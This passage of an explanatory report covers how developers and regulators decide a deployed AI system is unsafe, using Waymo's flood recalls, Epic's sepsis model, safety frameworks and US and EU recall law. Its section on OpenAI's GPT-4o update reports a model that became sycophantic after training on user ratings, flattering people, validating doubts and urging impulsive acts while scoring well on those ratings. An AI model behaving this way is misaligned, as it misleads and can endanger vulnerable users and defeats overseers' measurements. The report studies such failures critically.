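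Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. It therefore didn't cover the fault behind Waymo's June 2026 recall, in which its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Effectiveness is often easier to measure than rare harm because the benefit should appear in ordinary use. Even so, hospitals installed the sepsis alert from the White House's example before outsiders had properly tested it. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released the model in 2018. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

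*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was only 33%. It generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already begun treating many of those with sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so it flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each patient it might have helped.

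The researchers also measured how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, which is called discrimination. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

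Much of this difference came from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to recognize sepsis that doctors already suspect. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted Epic's analysis given its definition of sepsis, but argued that this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

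Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the alert threshold was too low and that the hospital hadn't tuned the model. The threshold objection is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

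A later Michigan study supported Singh's explanation. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported that the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, but 62% using only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, close to chance, using only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model may still have helped some patients, because a mediocre alert can be useful if someone has time to check it. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a trial in which patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts. Pharmacists also received the alerts and valued them most.

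### What Epic's replacement model does better

Epic released a new model in August 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new model beat the old one at every site. But false alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours.

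Even the improved AUC depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model in two ways at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method, which takes one score per patient, gave an AUC of 0.86. For patients with sepsis, that score is the highest in the eight hours before onset, a window that researchers can identify only afterwards. When the team instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

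Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing some alarms, for example by muting further alerts on a patient for eight hours after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later true one. Their hospitals used the model without retraining it locally, so a tuned version might do better. Still, a hospital should test the model and its muting rule together before relying on either.

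The most important question is whether patients do better, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from a single health system, reports that 1.21% of inpatients died after staff began seeing the new model's alerts, compared with a statistical estimate of 1.82% without them. Antibiotic use also fell. These results are encouraging, but the study compared different periods instead of assigning patients at random, and sepsis was less common in the later period. Some of the improvement may have come from healthier patients or other changes in care.

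In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organizations still used the original model, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

### Why good results fail to carry over

A test result applies to the patients or roads tested, and those elsewhere can be quite different. The University of Michigan had to set a sepsis model's alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. The model was also less accurate at the two large referral hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Waymo notes that the cities in its driving comparison get no appreciable snow, so its record is not evidence of safety on icy streets.

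A system can also become less accurate in the same place as conditions change, which engineers call drift. The system can cause the change itself. If an alert prompts a nurse to arrange a blood culture and a doctor to prescribe antibiotics, the alert may appear more accurate only because staff responded to it, since researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed, which is reassuring, but they note that the problem has no standard solution.

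Tests of the software alone also miss problems in how people use it, and these can cancel out its benefit. People may start to ignore a system that is usually wrong, which is called alert fatigue. If it is usually right, they may stop checking it, an effect known as automation bias. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars lose concentration and often trust the technology too much. A more reliable system can make this worse because its supervisor gets less practice at catching mistakes.

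Updates make the evidence out of date. The 2021 sepsis study did not test the model Epic released a year later, and the first large multicenter test of that model appeared only in 2026. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few per version for reliable statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect on safety, but it can hide a recent decline in safety.

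If Waymo replaced its driving software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles, at 4 million miles a week. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would show only that a version's death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the national rate. Injuries would provide a quicker check. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their current rate, about 12. A new version that was as dangerous as the average human driver would therefore be noticeable within a month, but one that had become dangerous only at closed freeway ramps probably would not.

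## How do developers decide that a released system is unsafe?

Developers often have to decide that a released system is unsafe before they have the statistics to prove it. A monthly crash rate would probably not reveal that a robotaxi's new software misreads closed freeway ramps, but one car driving into a closed ramp might. Someone at the company then has to judge whether the event was a fluke or a sign of a fault, how many people the fault could hurt, and whether to restrict the system before engineers know the cause.

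Waymo and OpenAI have each disclosed one such decision in enough detail to follow it almost day by day. In April 2026 a flood swept away an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day and decided on a recall four days later. A year earlier, OpenAI had released a ChatGPT update despite doubts among some of its own testers, and it began to roll the update back four days later.

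### From a signal to a decision

Developers usually see the first signs of a fault in complaints, incident reports, logs or outside tests. Complaints are the easiest to collect, but people complain only about what they notice. For example, a doctor who never received an alert from Epic's first sepsis model had no reason to complain about the cases it missed.

After an incident, developers can search their logs for similar cases. If a robotaxi drives into water, for example, engineers can look through the fleet's records for other cars that slowed down at a flood but kept going, including those that got through. These near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents and can reveal the same fault.

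The developer then triages problems, sorting them by severity (how badly the fault could hurt someone), likelihood (how often it appears per mile or per user) and exposure (the number of miles or users). Multiplying likelihood by exposure gives the expected number of incidents. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would recur about every two and a half weeks. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, a fault that harms one in a million of them each week would harm 500 people a week.

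Likelihood is very hard to estimate after a single incident. If a company has seen one event, the expected average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 events, at 95% confidence, so severity should carry more weight in the decision. Waymo says it rates a problem by the worst outcome it could plausibly have had, so an empty car in a creek would be rated as seriously as one with a family inside.

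Engineers use root-cause analysis to find out why the system failed. They can replay the logs in a simulator, changing one thing at a time to see whether the failure disappears. A robotaxi's software might have missed an obstacle, detected it but responded wrongly, or relied on an outdated map, and each of these needs a different repair. A repair based on an incomplete diagnosis may fix only some cases. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another recall that Waymo had to announce over closed freeway lanes in November 2026, and an incomplete diagnosis is one possible reason for it.

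This analysis can take weeks, so it is safer to restrict the system first and diagnose it afterwards. Someone must have the authority to stop operations at short notice, even at night or when sales staff object. The company also needs a written record of what it knew, what it decided and why, so that people can later tell whether managers made a reasonable mistake or ignored a warning.

### Who can stop Waymo's cars?

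Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Engineers on call around the clock can also take all or part of the fleet off the road before either body meets.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described how the two bodies worked together on its recall over freeway construction zones. The committee met the day after seven cars entered closed lanes, and restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes. The board reviewed the matter on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later.

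Because the restrictions were already in force, the board could take that extra week without exposing passengers to the fault. Waymo also lost freeway fares during the delay, which gave it a reason to hurry. Without restrictions, a company has a reason to delay, because it keeps earning money while it studies the problem.

The committee's members come from Waymo's safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams. The board consists of executives from safety, engineering and product. Together they have the relevant expertise, but they all work for Waymo, and some are also responsible for making the product succeed.

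### The flooded-road recall

On the night of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek.

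The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving at times and in places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. On April 24 the Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. NHTSA's letter of acknowledgment, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates Waymo's report May 1, the last day allowed under the law's five-working-day limit, but the published form is dated May 6.

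Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it made this decision. It told NHTSA so, listed the new restrictions as an interim remedy, and left the space for the cause of the defect blank. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo was right to issue the recall before it could explain and repair the fault, because the public and the regulator would otherwise have learned of the danger much later.

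The car had detected the water, so the failure lay at least partly in how the software responded. Choosing the right response is difficult because cars can cross shallow water safely, depth is hard to judge from the surface, and stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash. Too much caution also causes problems. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes.

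Waymo's chronology begins on April 20, but about two weeks earlier, high water had caught another empty Waymo car in San Antonio. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that cars had also got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo paused its Phoenix service for three days after that storm. But a company that rates problems by their worst plausible outcome should have treated a stranded passenger as a serious warning. Waymo may have done so, since it described the April 20 restrictions as "additional". Its response to the car in the creek looks fast, but it looks much slower when timed from the Phoenix incidents.

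The interim remedy failed within a month. On May 20 more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before the service issued one, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A rider told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church parking lot. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would handle a flood from a broken water main, which no weather alert would predict.

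Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio remained closed. Atlanta reopened after a week, AJC reported. San Antonio reopened in September, when Waymo said it had improved its weather alerts and its cars' ability to detect floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The company still suspends service in some storms. It did so across the Bay Area on November 18, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

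Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about virtual recalls, told Transport Topics that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. Suspending service protects passengers more reliably than restricting it based on forecasts, as long as the company acts before flooding starts, but it also leaves people without the service when they may need it most.

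### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A chatbot's failures can be harder to notice than a robotaxi ending up in a creek, because users may enjoy them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such answers could endanger someone in a mental health crisis who asks a chatbot whether to act on a delusion.

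The fault came partly from training. OpenAI refines a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

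Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which measure a model's performance on prepared sets of tasks. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the company had just trained the model on those ratings. A model trained this way will probably get good ratings whether or not its advice is good.

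OpenAI got a better warning from its staff than from its numbers. It asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favorable numbers, and it launched the update because the trial users had liked it. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

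OpenAI monitored the reaction for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Like Waymo, OpenAI used a quick interim measure while it prepared a slower one. The rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault and OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers.

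Far more people were exposed than in Waymo's case. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update to them in about a day, whereas Waymo introduces new software to its fleet in stages. A slower release would have reached fewer people with the sycophantic version, but it might also have delayed the complaints that exposed the problem.

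In that first account, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. It didn't disclose until the second account, published on May 2, that it had received a warning before launch and overruled it. This is the most useful fact in either account because it shows that OpenAI's judgment failed as well as its measurements.

OpenAI then changed its launch review. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. The new tests should detect another sycophantic model, but not faults that nobody has thought of. To find those, OpenAI must rely on its testers' impressions, and its managers still decide how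 much doubt is enough to stop a launch.

### Thresholds set before release

OpenAI had no preset rule that would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The leading AI companies have tried to write such rules for more extreme dangers. Their safety frameworks list capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies then test new models for these capabilities.

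Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. When a model crosses a threshold, the company should withhold or restrict it until the safeguards are good enough, so the model may still reach the market. The company usually also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

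In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Since July 8 the company has followed its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is organized around a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports and outside review of those reports.

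In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which he led. He argues that people had come to see the policy as a promise to pause even if competitors did not, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and had invited people to hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

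Karnofsky has a point, since a company that pauses alone may just let a less careful competitor take the lead. But a threshold is most useful when keeping to it puts the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic's rewrite shows that a company can change a threshold it set for itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2. That month, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organizations, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers found them.

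In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The restriction therefore had a sound basis, though the size of the danger was uncertain. A formal threshold may not have required it, because Anthropic's policies from 2024 and 2025 set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but treated hacking as a capability for further study. The decision looks more like a judgment about one model than the result of a rule.

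In April Anthropic had limited who could use its most capable model. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, but restricted what they could use it for. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. This kind of scope restriction lets far more people benefit than limiting access does, but it works only if the safeguards recognize dangerous requests, including those that a hacker has disguised. False alarms do relatively little harm, because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model.

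These thresholds would not have stopped the GPT-4o update. They cover catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks, whereas the update was dangerous in ordinary conversations with vulnerable people. OpenAI has acknowledged that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

### When the company judges its own product

Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic all made these decisions about products they earn money from. A company can still act responsibly, as Waymo did when it gave up months of fares in San Antonio. But Waymo also had to report its recall to a federal regulator, and a flood had carried off one of its cars in public. OpenAI faced neither kind of pressure before its launch, and the evidence for launching came from satisfied customers. This suggests that a company's internal procedures work better when outsiders can see the failure.

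An independent safety officer is one possible remedy. Anthropic's original policy required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI notes that later versions kept the role. But appointing an officer doesn't guarantee independence. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the official investigation found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program they were supposed to check. It recommended a separate technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. An AI company's safety officer would need similar protection, and a power to block releases that the chief executive couldn't easily override. OpenAI's testers lacked that power when they correctly sensed a problem with GPT-4o.

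Setting triggers in advance would leave less to judgment, and clinical trials provide the best evidence for doing so. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. An independent board monitored the results against limits set in advance. In 1989 the researchers stopped two of the drugs early on the board's advice, because 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. Like the GPT-4o update, which did well on user ratings, these drugs did well on the measure that doctors had been watching, even though they increased deaths.

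A robotaxi company could adopt a similar rule, for example by suspending service throughout a city as soon as any car drives into water it can't cross. Such a rule might have suspended service in San Antonio two weeks earlier. However, developers can write triggers only for harms they have anticipated and can measure. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the update, but it had no launch test for sycophancy and so no measurement on which to set a limit.

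Employees may notice dangers that no trigger covers, which is the argument for protecting whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds it studied at large US companies, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Fraud differs from a safety defect, but the study shows that insiders are a valuable source and have good reason to stay silent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires whistleblower protections at large AI developers, but it is too early to tell whether more employees will speak up.

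Outside assessors can look for problems without relying on an employee to speak up. Waymo commissioned audits of its safety case and its remote assistance program, and CleanTechnica (2025), which strongly supports the company, treated the results as confirmation that both were thorough. Five months later, a Waymo car drove into the San Antonio flood. The audits may still have been accurate, because a well-run safety program can miss a hazard. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This addresses a weakness of commissioned audits, where the company picks its own auditor.

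The newest arrangement places assessors inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

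Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report found that the New York Fed's staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. AI assessors could develop the same habit, especially if they rely on the company's goodwill for continued access.

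METR's evaluators have less power than bank examiners, whose agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish a finding that an Anthropic model is dangerous, but Anthropic decides whether to keep selling it.

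## When can the law force an AI product off the market?

A regulator, unlike an outside evaluator, can overrule the company. How fast it can do so depends on which law covers the product. California can suspend a robotaxi company's permit immediately, but a federal vehicle recall can take years if the manufacturer contests it. No US agency has a clear power to recall a chatbot. The EU's AI Act will give national authorities firm deadlines for removing dangerous high-risk systems, but most of the duties those authorities will enforce don't start until December 2027 or August 2028.

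### What US vehicle law counts as a safety defect

NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests how well software drives. The agency's main power over a faulty robotaxi is therefore the recall. According to NHTSA's public guide *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a defect relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury when a crash happens.

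Two court cases against General Motors in the 1970s made this test more specific. In the first, about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their cause. How many failures are significant depends partly on how important the component is to safety. In the second, about steering parts in old Cadillacs, the court found an unreasonable risk even though the failures had injured few people. Both rulings suit AI well, because NHTSA doesn't have to find a faulty line of code, which may not exist, or wait for someone to get hurt.

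A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. Without "should have known", a company could delay the deadline by delaying its decision that a defect exists. In 2020 Hyundai and Kia agreed to penalties totaling $210 million, some of it deferred, after NHTSA accused them of recalling cars with engine defects too late. A Hyundai engineer had reported the problem, and NHTSA later paid him more than $24 million under its whistleblower program.

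### From a complaint to an ordered recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation had just over 90 staff in 2020 and received more than 6,000 complaints a month. It also reads manufacturers' reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Staff use a grid to rate possible defects by how often they occur, how badly they could hurt someone, and whether a driver or passenger would notice them in time. A potentially fatal fault gets the top rating at a lower frequency if it is hidden than if it is obvious. Faults in driving software should often count as hidden, because a passenger in the back seat can't tell that the car has misread a closed ramp until it drives onto it.

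A formal case usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators demand documents and incident records from the manufacturer. If they need more evidence, they begin an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests and questions to competitors. A panel of NHTSA experts may then review the case before the agency sends the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall.

If the manufacturer refuses, a senior NHTSA official can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, according to the agency's training slides. The vehicle safety statute, published on GovInfo, requires the agency to notify the manufacturer immediately. The company can then present its case, usually at a public meeting, before NHTSA makes a final decision and orders a recall. If the company still refuses, the Justice Department can sue.

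This process is slow. NHTSA's web page *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis, up from four and 12 months in the older slides. A case that needs both stages can now take 26 months before NHTSA asks for a recall. At its current pace, Waymo's fleet would drive about 450 million miles in that period, and the company might replace the software under investigation many times.

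These are also only targets. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) is a government audit of the defects office, and its title is its main finding. In 2015, the agency began investigating ARC Automotive's airbag inflators because they could burst and throw metal at people in the car. It asked ARC for a recall in April 2023, and ARC refused. NHTSA issued an initial decision that September and another in mid-2024, but nine years after opening the case, it still hadn't ordered a recall.

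### Why most recalls are called voluntary

Cases like ARC's are rare because manufacturers nearly always give in earlier. In 2019 NHTSA processed 966 recalls but opened only 37 investigations. Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled*, a guide for car buyers, notes that most recalls are described as voluntary even though an NHTSA investigation prompted many of them. NHTSA calls a recall that follows its urging an "influenced recall".

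"Voluntary" here means only that NHTSA didn't issue an order. The law requires a manufacturer to conduct a recall once it knows of a safety defect. Resisting gains the company little, since an ordered recall involves the same repairs and letters as a voluntary one, and a public fight gives injured customers evidence for their lawsuits. A company that withholds information it owes an investigation can also be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

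NHTSA says that regular private meetings with manufacturers have led to more recalls and fewer formal investigations, and that recalls now come earlier in a vehicle's life, when owners are more likely to get the repair. But the agency publishes the main documents from a formal investigation, and private meetings produce no such record, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the manufacturer's account of when it learned of the defect.

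NHTSA can also put pressure on a whole industry. In 2026 it wrote to developers of self-driving cars about how the vehicles behave around emergency crews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the letter as a call to action with no binding force. NHTSA named no company and set no performance standard, but it told developers to bring solutions to meetings with the agency and warned of enforcement against those that failed to act.

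Even an ordered recall might not take cars off the road. Dealers can't sell a new vehicle under recall until they have repaired it, but NHTSA can only urge owners to stop driving it. The sales ban has little effect on a robotaxi company, which keeps its cars and sells rides.

### State permits are faster

A state that issues permits for driverless cars can stop them far more quickly. California's DMV can suspend a company's permit immediately if it decides the company's vehicles aren't safe for the public, as it did with General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, in October 2023. The company can ask for a hearing, but the suspension stays in effect in the meantime. The rules the state adopted in April 2026 also let the DMV impose narrower restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, speed, where the cars may drive and in what weather.

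Regulators can act faster through a permit because the company has to keep showing that it qualifies, whereas NHTSA must prove that a product has a defect. The narrower limits should also make regulators more willing to act, since shutting down an entire service over one type of road is hard to defend.

Permits have limits. California can't stop the same cars in Arizona, and its driverless permits don't cover a Tesla whose owner is supposed to supervise the software. Congress may also take away some of the states' power. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill in February 2026 and that it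 would override state laws on the subject.

### Medical devices and the FDA's three classes

The FDA sorts device recalls into three classes by the danger to patients. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. In Class III, harm is unlikely. Software that tells a radiotherapy machine to deliver ten times the right dose would be Class I. A misspelled menu would be Class III at most, and fixing it might not count as a recall.

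As with cars, companies start nearly all device recalls themselves. The maker must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting a repair or removal meant to reduce a health risk. It must also report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days of learning of them, or within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

If a company won't act, the FDA can order a recall in two steps. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The company can get a hearing within 10 days, after which the FDA can turn the order into a recall. The test is the same as for a Class I recall. The FDA rarely needs this power. The procedure suits software better than NHTSA's does, because use of the device stops while the company disputes the order.

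Because the test concerns harm, it covers a useless device only if relying on it could seriously injure someone. For other useless devices, the FDA would normally go to court to seize the stock or stop the company from selling it. Seizure is of little use against software because there is no stock to seize.

Much hospital software is also outside the FDA's reach. In 2016 Congress excluded programs that advise clinicians, as long as the clinician can independently review the reasons for the advice. Since then, people have disputed how far this exclusion covers models that give a score without a clear explanation. Hospitals installed Epic's original sepsis model without FDA clearance.

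### Consumer goods and the 24-hour rule

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household products in the United States, including toys and home robots, and has the strictest reporting deadline of the three federal agencies. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that isn't sure whether it must report can normally take up to 10 working days to investigate.

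Whether a hazard is substantial depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk. If a talking toy gives a child dangerous advice once, the hazard might not qualify on numbers alone if only that toy is defective, but every toy sold is defective if they all run the same model and can give the same answer.

The CPSC's power to order a recall is much weaker than its reporting rule. Unless the company agrees to a recall, the agency must hold a formal hearing, and the company can then go to court. The CPSC sued Amazon in July 2021 over goods that included faulty carbon monoxide detectors and issued its final order in January 2025. If the danger is imminent, the agency can ask a federal judge to act sooner. It usually has to give a company 15 days' notice before publicly naming its product, which delays even a warning. Fines are capped at $17.15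 million for a related series of violations, which is very little for a large technology company.

The CPSC's authority clearly covers software inside a physical product. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence the alarm by waving could delay it in a real fire. Nest turned the feature off over the internet. The law defines a consumer product as an "article", and it remains unsettled whether that includes software sold on its own, such as an app or a chatbot. The CPSC could therefore have the authority to recall a teddy bear that contains an AI model but not a phone app that uses the same model.

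### What the EU's AI Act will require

Like the US laws, the AI Act puts the first duty on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider initially chooses which of these remedies to use. It must also tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause at once and inform the authorities.

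*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. For example, the Act treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. If the software ranks a call too low and the patient's health is seriously harmed, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if the patient dies. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a gas network. In all these cases, the provider must report sooner if it has already established a likely link to its system, and it can file an incomplete report first.

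After such a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawal or recall if the risk is serious. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. This rule matters more for software than for other products because developers naturally want to patch a fault right away, and the patch may erase the evidence. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so the rule needn't delay an urgent repair.

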